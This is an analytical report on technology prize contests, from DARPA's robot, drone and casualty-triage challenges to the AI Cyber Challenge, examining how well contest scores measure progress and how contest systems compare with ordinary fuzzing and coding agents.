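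The closest study of contestants' careers is of schoolchildren in FIRST, an American organisation that runs robot contests for schools. Researchers at Brandeis University followed 822 new participants and 451 other pupils from mathematics and science classes at the same schools and organisations (*FIRST 10 Year Longitudinal Study*, 2024). After ten years, 63 per cent of the participants reported working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, against 42 per cent of the comparison group, according to the *FIRST Longitudinal Study Final Report*. At university, 61 per cent of the participants had chosen engineering or computer science as their main subject, against 26 per cent of the comparison group.

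These are large differences, but the contest may not explain all of them. The participants were already more interested in science and technology, and more of their parents worked in those fields. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. Two-thirds of the participants answered the final survey, compared with 82 per cent of the other pupils. Only 60 per cent of the whole sample had jobs by then. Teenagers are also probably easier to draw into a field than the professors and engineers who enter DARPA's contests.

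The FIRST study also gives a good reason to distrust contestants' own accounts. Former participants often said that FIRST had taught them teamwork, leadership and communication. But the researchers had asked both groups about such skills every year and found no significant difference, so they eventually dropped the questions.

It is also hard to tell from studies of winners whether a contest caused their later success. *What If I Had Participated?* (2026) notes that top performers in school science contests go on to publish and patent more than others. But in the German Physics Olympiad, the main predictor of success in the first two rounds was skill at solving physics problems, and pupils with that skill might have done well in science without a contest. Urmson and Agha might also have done well without one.

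### China's versions of the contests

China held its first national contest for driverless vehicles, the Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge, in 2009, two years after the Urban Challenge. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state research funder, started it with seven teams, including one from the University of Parma in Italy. *TiEV* (2018), a report from Tongji University, calls the contest China's equivalent of the Urban Challenge and says that more than thirty universities, as well as companies, took part over eight years. Tongji started a driverless car project in 2015 and entered the next two contests.

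DARPA stopped after three races in four years, but the Chinese contest reached its thirteenth edition in November 2023, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University (2023). A yearly contest gives new teams a reason to form long after the first one. The Chinese contest was also part of a larger research programme, which spent 190 million yuan (about $32 million) between 2008 and 2017, according to Wang's *AI and Intelligent Vehicles Future Challenge (IVFC) in China*. China therefore combined grants with a contest. Its research on driverless vehicles was older than both, since the Beijing Institute of Technology and other universities had built one in the 1990s.

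The copying is clearest in cyber security. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes how Chinese officials followed the Cyber Grand Challenge from its announcement. China held its own version in 2017, a year after the American final, and the teams decorated their computers with similar coloured lights. Only three of the 22 teams came from abroad, and China's National University of Defense Technology won. By 2021 China had held at least a dozen such contests, including preliminary rounds, and the military was running some of them. DARPA did not announce another large public contest for automated software repair until 2023.

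Winners received only about $50,000, which would pay for very little work under the basic contest model. But Cary argues that Chinese universities and companies had a stronger reason to enter than the money, because the Communist Party wanted the technology and staying out could be politically risky. Cary also suggests that the military may use a student contest to find recruits.

The Chinese army also holds trials for ground robots. The 2016 event attracted 73 teams from 44 organisations, according to Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* (2016). The 2018 event attracted 136 teams from 61 organisations, according to defence ministry figures in Asymmetric Dialogue's *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018). These numbers may reflect pressure to attend as much as new interest, and they have the same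 weakness as DARPA's count of 195 teams. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has since found 14 challenges in Chinese military documents from 2023 and 2024, most of them for drones and other unmanned systems.

A recent civilian example is the National Safety Emergency Rescue Robot Competition, which held its final in Guangzhou on 23 October 2026. *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026), from the state newspaper People's Daily Online, reports that 29 teams competed in high-rise fire rescue and natural disaster response. Robots carried loads over muddy ground, searched smoke-filled rooms and broke through concrete. The tasks resemble those of DARPA's 2015 Robotics Challenge, although this alone doesn't show that the organisers copied it. People directed the robots from a safe distance, so the final did not test full autonomy. The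 report gives no completion rates to compare with DARPA's. The day after the final, the city unveiled an industrial group meant to turn the results into products.

Europe has also held trials for military ground robots and a contest for cars that drive cooperatively. Egypt's defence ministry sponsors a yearly contest for unmanned vehicles. Teams from China's National University of Defense Technology won both the land and sea events in the seventh edition, according to the university's website.

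### Does the country that pays keep a lead?

A contest increases the sponsor's lead only if it speeds up the sponsor's own country more than its rivals:

$$\text{change in lead} = A_{\text{home}} - A_{\text{abroad}}$$

Each $A$ is the acceleration in years. If the American races brought driverless cars forward by three years in the United States and by two in China, the American lead grew by only one year.

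DARPA's contests have been quite open. Foreign teams could enter the 2007 race if they had an American team leader, according to *Engineering Autonomous Driving Software* (2014). For the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA offered up to $4.5 million to a team at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Contestants also published their methods and sold their equipment. At the Chinese driverless contest in 2018, 20 of the 27 teams used lidars from David Hall's company, Velodyne Lidar (2019). Neither Velodyne nor American lidar customers had a lasting advantage. By 2023 the Chinese company Hesai was selling more lidars than any American maker, and Velodyne had merged with a rival.

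The US lead over China in driverless taxis has also been short. Baidu began charging for driverless rides in August 2022, less than two years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix. In early 2025, Baidu provided a little under half as many rides as Waymo. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without DARPA's races.

Software is even easier to copy. After the Cyber Grand Challenge, the Chinese company Huawei downloaded code that the third-placed team, Shellphish, had published, according to CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners*. One Chinese team reportedly entered the 2017 contest with code copied from an American contestant but did not win, so the code was evidently not enough without people who knew how to improve it.

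China has chosen to share less. At Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest, the organisers report the flaws contestants find to the companies that can fix them. Chinese teams stopped attending in 2018, and that year the Chinese government said contestants at home must report flaws to it. Insurance Journal (2025) explains that later laws require researchers to report any flaw within 48 hours and bar them from sharing it freely until the government has dealt with it. China can therefore learn from open contests abroad while revealing less of its own results. But foreign experts have less reason to take part, and companies elsewhere may have to wait longer to repair their products.

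Secrecy makes sense if the sponsor mainly wants a military advantage, but less so for software repair, since an American hospital is safer if its foreign suppliers can also fix their programs. A sponsor can also keep some of the benefit by giving the winners customers at home. After the 2016 contest, Huawei contacted ForAllSecure, and DARPA had no rule against such talks. ForAllSecure ignored the approach, partly because ties to Huawei could have hurt its business in the United States.

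## Contest records for walking, underground, rescue and flying robots

DARPA could judge a driverless car by whether it crossed the finishing line. In its later robot contests, the agency mostly gave points for tasks, and it changed the tasks between rounds. The scores are good evidence of what the robots could do on the day, but much weaker evidence of how fast they were improving.

### Walking robots in 2013 and 2015

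DARPA launched its Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, when radiation kept people out of parts of the plant. In the 2015 final, a robot had to drive a small vehicle, climb out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, get past rubble, climb some stairs and complete a surprise task. People operated the robots remotely, so the contest did not test full autonomy.

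Pellerin (2013) reports that the Japanese team SCHAFT scored highest at the December 2013 trials, with 27 of a possible 32 points. Most of the 16 teams did far worse. Three scored nothing, and only four earned any points for driving, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. DARPA then made the test much stricter.

| | Trials, 2013 | Final, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
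| Teams | 16 | 23 |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes for each task | One hour for all eight tasks |
| Power | Through a cable | On board |
| Protection against falls | A tether | None |
| Radio link to the operators | Constant | Degraded |
| Best result | 27 of 32 points | All eight tasks in under 45 minutes |

Results were better in 2015 than in 2013 despite harder conditions, so the robots and their operators had clearly improved. It is hard to say by how much, because no team ran the same course under the same conditions in both years. SCHAFT, which Google had bought, left the contest in 2014, so the best robot of 2013 never ran the final course.

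DARPA also offered more than prize money. It gave several teams the use of Atlas, a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics had built under a DARPA contract. After the trials, DARPA (2013) announced that eight teams could receive up to $1 million each to prepare for the final, or as much as $8 million in total, compared with a purse of $3.5 million. The leading teams were mostly established groups. A table from Silicon Valley Robotics, which published a version of the Robohub article, has four of the same names in the top six in both years.

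Many robots fell over in the 2015 final, and Sofge (2015), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, judged the whole contest a failure. But Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* points out that tethers caught the robots that fell in 2013. Spectators therefore saw more falls in 2015, even though the robots had not got worse.

Several of the best teams did well partly because their robots avoided walking on two legs. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels, which made it faster and more stable, according to Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge*. Carnegie Mellon's third-placed robot had tracks on its limbs. These designs are sensible if the sponsor wants a robot that can turn a valve, but they make the scores a poor measure of progress in walking.

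Operators affected the results as much as the robots did. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes a robot whose software detected when a serious failure was about to happen, stopped, and let a remote operator take over. The robot completed the final without falling. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, the team said that finding better ways to avoid and survive operator errors would be the most cost-effective way to improve robots. In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) found that teams did better when they balanced the operator's role with what the robot could do for itself.

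### What one or two runs can miss

A contest score can understate what a robot can do. The German team NimbRo completed seven of the eight tasks in 34 minutes, faster than any other team with seven points. It scored zero on the stairs because it had run short of development time and its robot got tangled in debris. Directly afterwards, the same robot climbed stairs in the team's laboratory in 149 seconds, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), although the laboratory was an easier setting.

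A score can also overstate ability, because each team had two runs and only the better one counted. *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) gives an idea of how much. It reports 33 timed runs by Valkyrie, a NASA humanoid that had scored nothing at the 2013 trials, at tasks for dealing with improvised bombs. Nineteen runs succeeded, ten ended in falls, and four ended with the robot's legs in a position from which it couldn't recover. At that success rate of 58 per cent, a robot has an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. Even in the best runs, Valkyrie spent half the time waiting for its operators.

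Before the final, DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, expected the contest to bring advances that were 10 to 15 years away within reach. This was too optimistic for humanoids in disasters. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which classifies how different kinds of robot fail, found that balance or gait was the visible problem in 32 per cent of 1,073 humanoid cases. *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Army was still using a contest in October 2026 to explore what humanoids might do for it.

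Four-legged robots became useful sooner. By 2025 DARPA expected "widely available outdoor robotic platforms" to cope with the ground in its Triage Challenge, according to its 2025 *Systems Competition* page. One of these was Spot, sold by Boston Dynamics, which had developed its early four-legged robots under DARPA contracts. Contracts and customers therefore probably deserve more credit for four-legged robots than prizes do.

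### Searching tunnels and caves

In the Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched for objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies that stood in for survivors. A find counted only if the team identified the object and reported its location to within five metres. One person at the entrance supervised each team's robots. Because rock blocked the radio signals, many robots dropped small radio relays behind them. A robot that went beyond the last relay had to explore by itself and come back into range before time ran out for its finds to count.

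The contest rewarded autonomy more directly than the Robotics Challenge had, since an operator can't steer a robot without a signal. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki et al., 2022) reports that the four-legged robots of the winning team, CERBERUS, walked more than 1.7 kilometres in the final without falling. The robots had learned to walk in simulation, through a method the researchers could have developed without a contest.

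| Round | Place | Winner | Winning score, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, August 2019 | Mines near Pittsburgh | Explorer | 25 |
| Urban, February 2020 | Unfinished nuclear power plant | CoSTAR | 16 |
| Final, September 2021 | Cavern in Louisville, with tunnel, urban and cave sections | CERBERUS | 23 |

Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State, beat ten rivals to win the first event of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge (Spice, 2019, *CMU, OSU team wins first event in DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). Team CoSTAR won the Urban Circuit (The Robot Report, 2020, *Team CoSTAR wins Urban Circuit of DARPA Subterranean Challenge*). In the final, Explorer came fourth and CoSTAR fifth. CERBERUS and Australia's CSIRO tied on 23 points, and CERBERUS took the $2 million first prize because it had found its last object earlier.

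The contest did not show how much the human supervisors contributed. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) tested this in 16 missions based on the challenge, some with an operator who could direct the robots and some fully autonomous. Teams with an operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety problems, but the two did about equally well in routine conditions. The operators helped most by sending robots to promising areas and guiding them through places where the robots tended to make mistakes. After one autonomous run, an operator said that a Spot robot had got into a situation where a person would normally have stepped in.

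This experiment is more useful for judging autonomy than the contest's own results because it changed one thing while keeping the task the same. A sponsor could easily add such runs to a final, where the robots, course and judges are already in place.

### Robots that assess casualties

The Triage Challenge had three rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. DART, a team under the research organisation Battelle, scored highest in the first two, and the University of Maryland's RoboScout rose from third to second, according to the university's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again*.

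Many of the systems barely worked at first. In 2024, 11 teams made three runs each, and 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. DARPA's *Advancing the Future of Triage* explains that a team's final score was the average of its two best runs, so a single zero did not lower it. DART won with 92.5 points.

In 2025 the robots had to work without human control, in smoke and darkness, on courses that simulated an aeroplane crash and a night ambush. Comparing funded with self-funded teams gives mixed results. The averages below leave out team TTT, which scored nothing in either year.

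| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of funded teams | 42 | 468 |
| Average of self-funded teams | 52 | 323 |
| Best funded team | DART, 92.5 | DART, 728 |
| Best self-funded team | Coordinated Robotics, 84 | Coordinated Robotics, 546 |

Self-funded teams had a higher average than funded teams in 2024 but a lower one in 2025. The order changed partly because the two weakest funded teams of 2024 did not compete in 2025. Without them, the funded average for 2024 would have been about 55, slightly above the self-funded average.

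The results also depended on the course. In the night ambush, two self-funded teams scored highest, Coordinated Robotics with 279 and UAS-DTU with 278, while DART scored 192. The funded teams led overall because of their scores in the plane crash scenario. If DARPA had held only the night course, people might now cite the contest as proof that self-funded teams can beat government-funded ones.

The scoring of medical judgements also had a weakness. A robot earned four points for correctly reporting whether a casualty was bleeding severely and lost two for getting it wrong, so a robot that guessed by coin toss would average one point. If a quarter of the casualties were bleeding severely, a robot that reported no severe bleeding for anybody would average 2.5 points out of four, although it would miss every person who was bleeding to death. The penalty for missing a severe bleed was the same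 as for a false alarm, which might only waste a medic's time.

DARPA's *Systems Competition* page describes a different format for the November 2026 final, with four separate tests on finding casualties, quick assessment, detailed assessment of injuries and measuring vital signs. Teams that passed them without human control went on to a rescue exercise with human medics, which was scored separately and based partly on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time. In the scenario, according to Violante, a tornado had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some of them in basements, in cars or wandering about. RoboScout used three Spot robots and drones it had built itself.

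DARPA lists RoboScout as the winner of the $1.5 million grand prize and DART as the runner-up, with $500,000. Both were funded teams. DART also won three of the four prizes for individual tests. RoboScout won only the one for vital signs, but it worked best with medics. Its overall win supports DARPA's decision to test the whole task, as it had done with cars. UAS-DTU won $300,000 and Guardian Angel won $150,000, the two prizes reserved for self-funded teams.

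The rules gave an extra 15 points to teams whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60 per cent of the exercise. A team that earned 70 points for the rescue and got the bonus would therefore beat one that earned 80 but missed the threshold. A sponsor that wants to encourage autonomy may reasonably offer this bonus, but a hospital should look at the score without it. The hospital would also want to know how many people the same medics would have treated in time without robots, which none of the five measures in the score covers.

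### Why scores from different rounds are hard to compare

DART's score rose from 92.5 in 2024 to 728 in 2025, but the two scores can't be compared because DARPA had changed the points system. The winning scores in the Subterranean Challenge were each out of 40, but they are also hard to compare because the courses differed. They fell from 25 in the mines to 16 in the power plant, which had stairs and several floors, and then rose to 23. The robots surely didn't get worse in the six months between the mines and the power plant.

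One can think of a team's score $s$ in each round as its ability $a$, minus the difficulty of the course $d$, plus luck $e$. The change between two rounds is then

$$s_2 - s_1 = (a_2 - a_1) - (d_2 - d_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

The sponsor wants to measure how much the robots have improved, but the scores also depend on how hard the course is. If the robots improve by 20 points and the sponsor makes the course 20 points harder, the scores stay the same.

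A sponsor could solve much of this by keeping a robot from the first round, with its old software, and running it again in the second. For example, the old robot might score 60 on the old course and 35 on the new one, where the team's new robot scores 65. The team's score has risen by only 5 points between rounds, but its new robot beats the old one by 30 points on the same course. Each robot would need several runs to average out luck. The method would still favour some robots if the new course had a hazard, such as smoke, that affects cameras more than radar.

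Ranking teams against each other doesn't measure progress either. RoboScout had 79 per cent of DART's score in 2024 and 87 per cent in 2025, and it won the final. But the gap would also have narrowed if DART's robots had got worse.

Even on an identical course, scores can rise when the underlying technology has hardly changed. In the final of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for robots controlled remotely by a person, 12 teams ran the same ten-task course twice within two days. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (2024) reports that a few teams gained two points on the second run, usually through operator practice or small changes to hardware and software. If a sponsor reuses a course a year later, some of the improvement will come from teams learning that course.

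Sponsors have good reason to change their courses, since a robot that has memorised one building is of little use in another, but they could keep one part fixed. The four separate tests in the 2026 Triage final, each scored from 0 to 100, would suit this well if DARPA repeated them with new casualties in similar places.

### Drone racing against human champions

Drone racing avoids much of the problem because human pilots can fly the same track as autonomous drones. If the organisers build a harder track, the humans slow down too, so the ratio of the autonomous drone's time to the human's remains meaningful.

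In 2019 the defence company Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League held AlphaPilot, a contest for autonomous drones with a $1 million first prize. A team from Delft University of Technology won by completing the track in about 12 seconds. A professional human pilot then flew the same track in about half that time.

Four years later, a laboratory at the University of Zurich had a drone that could beat human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the drone, called Swift, which learned to race by trial and error in a simulator. It flew using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift raced three human champions on a track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. Its fastest race was about half a second quicker than the best human one.

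A drone exactly as good as its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about 21 per cent of the time, so Swift's 15 wins do not prove that it was better. But they show that it was roughly as good as a champion, which no autonomous drone had been in 2019. Eight of its ten losses were due to collisions, and only two to slower flying. The humans had a week to practise on the track and Swift had trained for it in simulation, so the races did not show how either would do on an unfamiliar track.

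Swift was a research project, not a contest entry. The laboratory that built it had come second in AlphaPilot, so the contest may have helped direct its work. But the most important advance came from training in simulation, which researchers were already using for other robots. AlphaPilot seems to have done more to show the state of the field, and perhaps give it a clear target, than to produce the breakthrough.

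In April 2025, at an event in Abu Dhabi with a $1 million purse, the Delft team's drone beat the other autonomous drones and then won a knockout against three human pilots, all former champions of the Drone Champions League. At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim narrowly beat the best autonomous drone. A single crash can decide a knockout, so neither result shows which is faster. Together they suggest that the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots are now close in speed, after a twofold difference in 2019.

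### Two targets that nobody reached in 2026

DARPA's Lift Challenge set a target of a drone that could carry four times its own weight. Ordinary drones with several rotors carry about their own weight or less. The best official result in August 2026 was 3.84 to 1, by the company AVIDrone, according to DARPA's *Lift Challenge results* (2026). Autonomy had little to do with the score, but the contest's records show unusually clearly where teams drop out.

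| Stage of the Lift Challenge | Teams |
|---|---|
| Applied | 489 |
| Met the technical and regulatory requirements | 225 |
| Received an invitation | 132 |
| Arrived | 76 |
| Passed the safety checks | 62 |
| Completed a scored run | 5 |

The safety checks at the event stopped 14 of the 76 teams that arrived. Of the 62 that DARPA allowed to fly, 57 never completed a scored run, and only 9 of 70 official runs produced a score. Earlier requirements had removed 264 applicants. DARPA doesn't separate those who lacked a workable design from those who couldn't satisfy the regulations, so its figures don't show how many good aircraft the rules kept from flying.

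Under the contest's rules, teams below the target got half the prize for their place, so AVIDrone received $1.25 million instead of $2.5 million. This rule is a useful compromise between a threshold prize and a ranked contest. Teams still have a strong reason to reach the target, and the sponsor doesn't have to decide after a near miss whether to make an exception.

XPRIZE Wildfire fell further short, awarding $4.55 million of its $11 million purse across two tracks, one for autonomous firefighting and one for detecting fires from space (XPRIZE, 2026). Mouallem followed the final of the autonomous track in Alaska and reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that nobody won the grand prize.

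That track began with 29 qualified teams, and 15 reached the semifinals. XPRIZE tested 13 systems in the field and chose five finalists, but only three were left when the final began. One finalist, the Canadian company FireSwarm, withdrew after raising money, to concentrate on paying customers. Withdrawals aren't always failures, since a sponsor that wants firefighting drones in use should be glad to lose a team for that reason.

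Aviation rules caused trouble for another team, Wildfire Quest, a partnership between Silicon Valley high school students and professional drone companies. The Federal Aviation Administration did not approve the team's capsule for dropping water on the fire. The team improvised with vacuum-sealed bags and a trapdoor, then withdrew hours before its test. XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why, so the FAA's decision may not have been the cause, though having to replace part of a system just before a final probably hurts a team's work.

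Approvals of this kind favor companies that already know how to get them, which works against a sponsor's hope of attracting outsiders. But they also test something that matters in real use, because a fire service can't fly an unapproved drone over a town. A sponsor could reduce the harm to newcomers by arranging approvals early for all entrants, including approvals for the parts that drop from the aircraft.

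Anduril, a large American defence company and the team with the most resources, also struggled. It failed to detect either of its first two test fires, and less than two hours of its eight-hour trial remained when it decided to make a third attempt. The $2.2 million that XPRIZE later gave it is therefore not evidence that its drones could do the whole task, which was to find and put out a fire within ten minutes.

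### What an unclaimed prize can show

An unclaimed threshold prize directly shows only that no entrant met the standard in that place at that time. How much more one can infer depends on the number of serious attempts, so losing teams before the final can make a task look harder than it is. If each of the three remaining Wildfire teams had a 20 per cent chance of meeting the goal, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that none of them did. If all 13 teams from the field tests had taken part with the same chance, it would have been only 5 per cent.

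The Alaska final is good evidence that these systems were not yet reliable. If each of the three teams had had a 70 per cent chance of success, all three would have failed less than 3 per cent of the time. The result gives little indication of whether reliable systems were one year or ten years away.

The unclaimed prize in the Lift Challenge does not show that the target was physically impossible. An aircraft from the company DefendTex reached a payload-to-weight ratio of 9.63 to 1, more than twice the target, but did not complete a scored run, which required carrying the load round a course. DARPA gave the company $500,000 for the most promising technology.

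An unclaimed prize is equally weak evidence about whether the contest speeded anything up. Nobody reached the Lift Challenge's target, but DARPA called the contest a success by its own definition and plans to fund further work on promising designs. That judgment may prove right, as it did after the failed desert race of 2004. But here too, nobody had run the best existing designs over the same course beforehand, so there is no baseline for judging progress.

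## The cyber challenges and how their systems compared with ordinary tools

The results of a software contest are easier to check than those of a robot contest, because researchers can keep the test and run other programs on it. In 2026, researchers published such a check of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which programs had to find and repair flaws in other programs without human help. Their study is the best evidence from any DARPA contest on whether the entrants could do something new or mainly did what ordinary tools already could.

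### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA's first cyber contest began with more than 100 teams, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the teams' cyber reasoning systems had to repair flaws in custom-built software that nobody had analysed before, and look for flaws that their opponents had not yet repaired. They also earned points for keeping the software working, because otherwise a system could have protected a program by switching it off. DARPA says the final lasted nearly twelve hours, but the event log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* shows 96 rounds in a little over nine.

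ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. According to Communications of the ACM, the second-placed system had 262,036, 3 per cent fewer. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that Mayhem won even though it crashed more than halfway through the final. Mayhem was then the first machine invited to the DEF CON conference's hacking tournament (DARPA, 2016), where it competed against human teams and came last of 15.

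The human tournament was a useful benchmark, as were the drone races against champions. But the final used artificial programs on a special operating system, so Mayhem's win was weak evidence of how well it would do on software that people use.

### Tasks and scoring in the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Hospitals, banks and public utilities depend on such programs, and volunteers maintain many of them. DARPA ran the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research. DARPA (2024) put the total prizes at $29.5 million. Unlike the systems in the 2016 contest, those in AIxCC could use large language models and did not attack each other.

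A semifinal in August 2024 cut the 42 entrants to seven. In the final a year later, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used up either budget.

The scored part of the final covered 24 open-source projects with 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws, basing them on old ones, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data. In some tasks, a system had to search a whole program. In others, it received a recent change to the code and had to find any flaw the change had introduced.

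| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links submissions about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points for proofs, repairs and verdicts decayed with time. A system got the full amount for an immediate submission and half for one at the deadline. It also lost points on a task if too many of its submissions there were wrong. If $r$ is the share that were right, the deductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit a multiplier of

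$$1-(1-r)^4$$

A system that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost none of its points. At 50 per cent it lost 6 per cent of them, and at 40 per cent it lost 13 per cent. The organisers wanted teams to be able to take risks without flooding developers with bad reports.

The penalty was mild, but it decided second place. Theori, a team of AI researchers and security professionals, lost 16.3 points to the penalty and finished third, 8.7 points behind the New York company Trail of Bits. That cost Theori $1.5 million, the difference between second and third prize.

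The two teams' repairs show how the scoring valued accuracy. Excluding duplicates, Trail of Bits submitted 24 repairs, of which 19 were right, and Theori submitted 63, of which 20 were right. Before the penalty for inaccuracy, the two teams earned almost the same number of points for repairs. A volunteer who had to check Theori's 43 wrong repairs would probably have wanted a heavier penalty. But most of the wrong repairs came in bursts on one or two tasks, so Theori was usually more accurate than its total suggests.

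### Counting the flaws and the dollars

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the number planted as 70, which the contest's administrator later corrected. The old number still appears elsewhere, including in DARPA's September podcast *AIxCC* (2025). The table's semifinal figures come from the award slides of Carney, the contest's manager, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

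| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first count | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The teams repaired 68 per cent of all planted flaws, up from 25 per cent. DARPA's announcement wrongly describes these figures as shares of the flaws the teams identified. Of the flaws they identified, the teams repaired 80 per cent, up from 68 per cent, which is a much smaller improvement.

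All of these totals also count a flaw if any one system dealt with it, so a hospital running a single system should expect lower numbers. The winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, repaired 31 flaws, according to *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the part of Atlantis that wrote repairs.

The share of flaws found rose from 37 per cent in the semifinal to 86 per cent in the final, which DARPA presents as a sign of how far the technology advanced in a year. The systems surely improved, but the two rounds were different tests. The semifinal used five projects, while the final used 24. The final also introduced the tasks that directed a system to a recent change, and these contained 30 of the 63 flaws. Teams in the final had larger budgets and newer language models. Two of the models they used most, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, had not been released by the semifinal.

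The rules for repairs also changed. In the semifinal, a system got credit for a repair only if it had also produced its own proof of the flaw, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. Other changes made the final harder, and the combined total came from seven teams instead of up to 42. DARPA could have settled the matter by running the semifinal systems on the final's flaws, which would have been much easier than keeping an old robot in working order.

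The contest's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. In Carney's slides, a success is any correct proof, repair, verdict or bundle, and total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after excluding duplicates. About 430 of those were correct, which makes the cost roughly $830 per correct submission. DARPA may have counted duplicates. One system, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

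For someone who wants safer software, the cost per repaired flaw matters more. Total spending came to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems repaired. The winner spent $103,300, or about $3,300 per repair. None of these figures includes two years of engineers' work. DARPA compares its $152 with the bounties companies pay for reported flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty pays for a real, previously unknown flaw and has to cover the finder's time.

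The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of them in August 2025, with 11 repairs. A year later, Zhang and colleagues counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 repaired. The later count is probably better, because the organisers were still reporting flaws to the projects' developers when DARPA announced its figure. Every finalist found at least one of these flaws, which is stronger evidence of practical value than finding planted ones.

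### What ordinary tools could do with the same flaws

To find out how much the contest systems added, Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary tools on the same 63 flaws. They searched for the flaws with parallel fuzzing, a form of automatic testing that runs a program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs and records any that make it crash. Developers have used fuzzing for many years, and every finalist's system included it. The researchers fuzzed each test program for up to six hours on 16 processor cores, repeated this three times and counted a flaw if any run found it.

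For repairs, they used Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent) and a simple repair agent taken from the winning system. Both ran on a language model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final. Each agent received a correct proof of the flaw and the crash report, and had three runs of up to three attempts each. Two experts then checked by hand every repair that passed the automatic tests.

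Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code repaired 33 and the simple agent 31, covering 36 different flaws between them. The following breakdown combines these results with the contest's totals.

| | Finding | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary tools and a contest system succeeded | 32 | 27 |
| Only a contest system succeeded | 22 | 16 |
| Only ordinary tools succeeded | 2 | 9 |
| Neither succeeded | 7 | 11 |
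| Total | 63 | 63 |

The 22 flaws in the second row are the best evidence that the contest systems had a new ability. Fourteen were in Java programs, where fuzzing found only 4 of 23 flaws. The other eight were in C programs, where fuzzing alone found 30 of 40. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that directed the system to a recent change, where language models could read the new code and reason about what might go wrong. Language models were also good at producing inputs in complicated formats, which random alterations rarely produce.

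But the comparison doesn't show how much of this ability came from the contest. The fuzzing baseline used no language model, so the 22 flaws reflect both the teams' work and models that AI companies were developing anyway. A stricter test would have had Claude Code search for the flaws as well. The winning team's account suggests that both the models and the teams' work mattered. Team Atlanta wrote that AI alone was not enough, and that traditional analysis tools remained essential but needed a great deal of adaptation.

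The repair test comes closer to isolating the teams' contribution, because both sides used language models. The gain is smaller in this test, with 43 repairs from seven contest systems and 36 from two ordinary agents. The contest systems had a harder job, because they had to divide their time among dozens of tasks and usually had to find a flaw before they could repair it, while the agents started with a correct proof of the flaw. But there were more contest systems, which gave them more chances to succeed.

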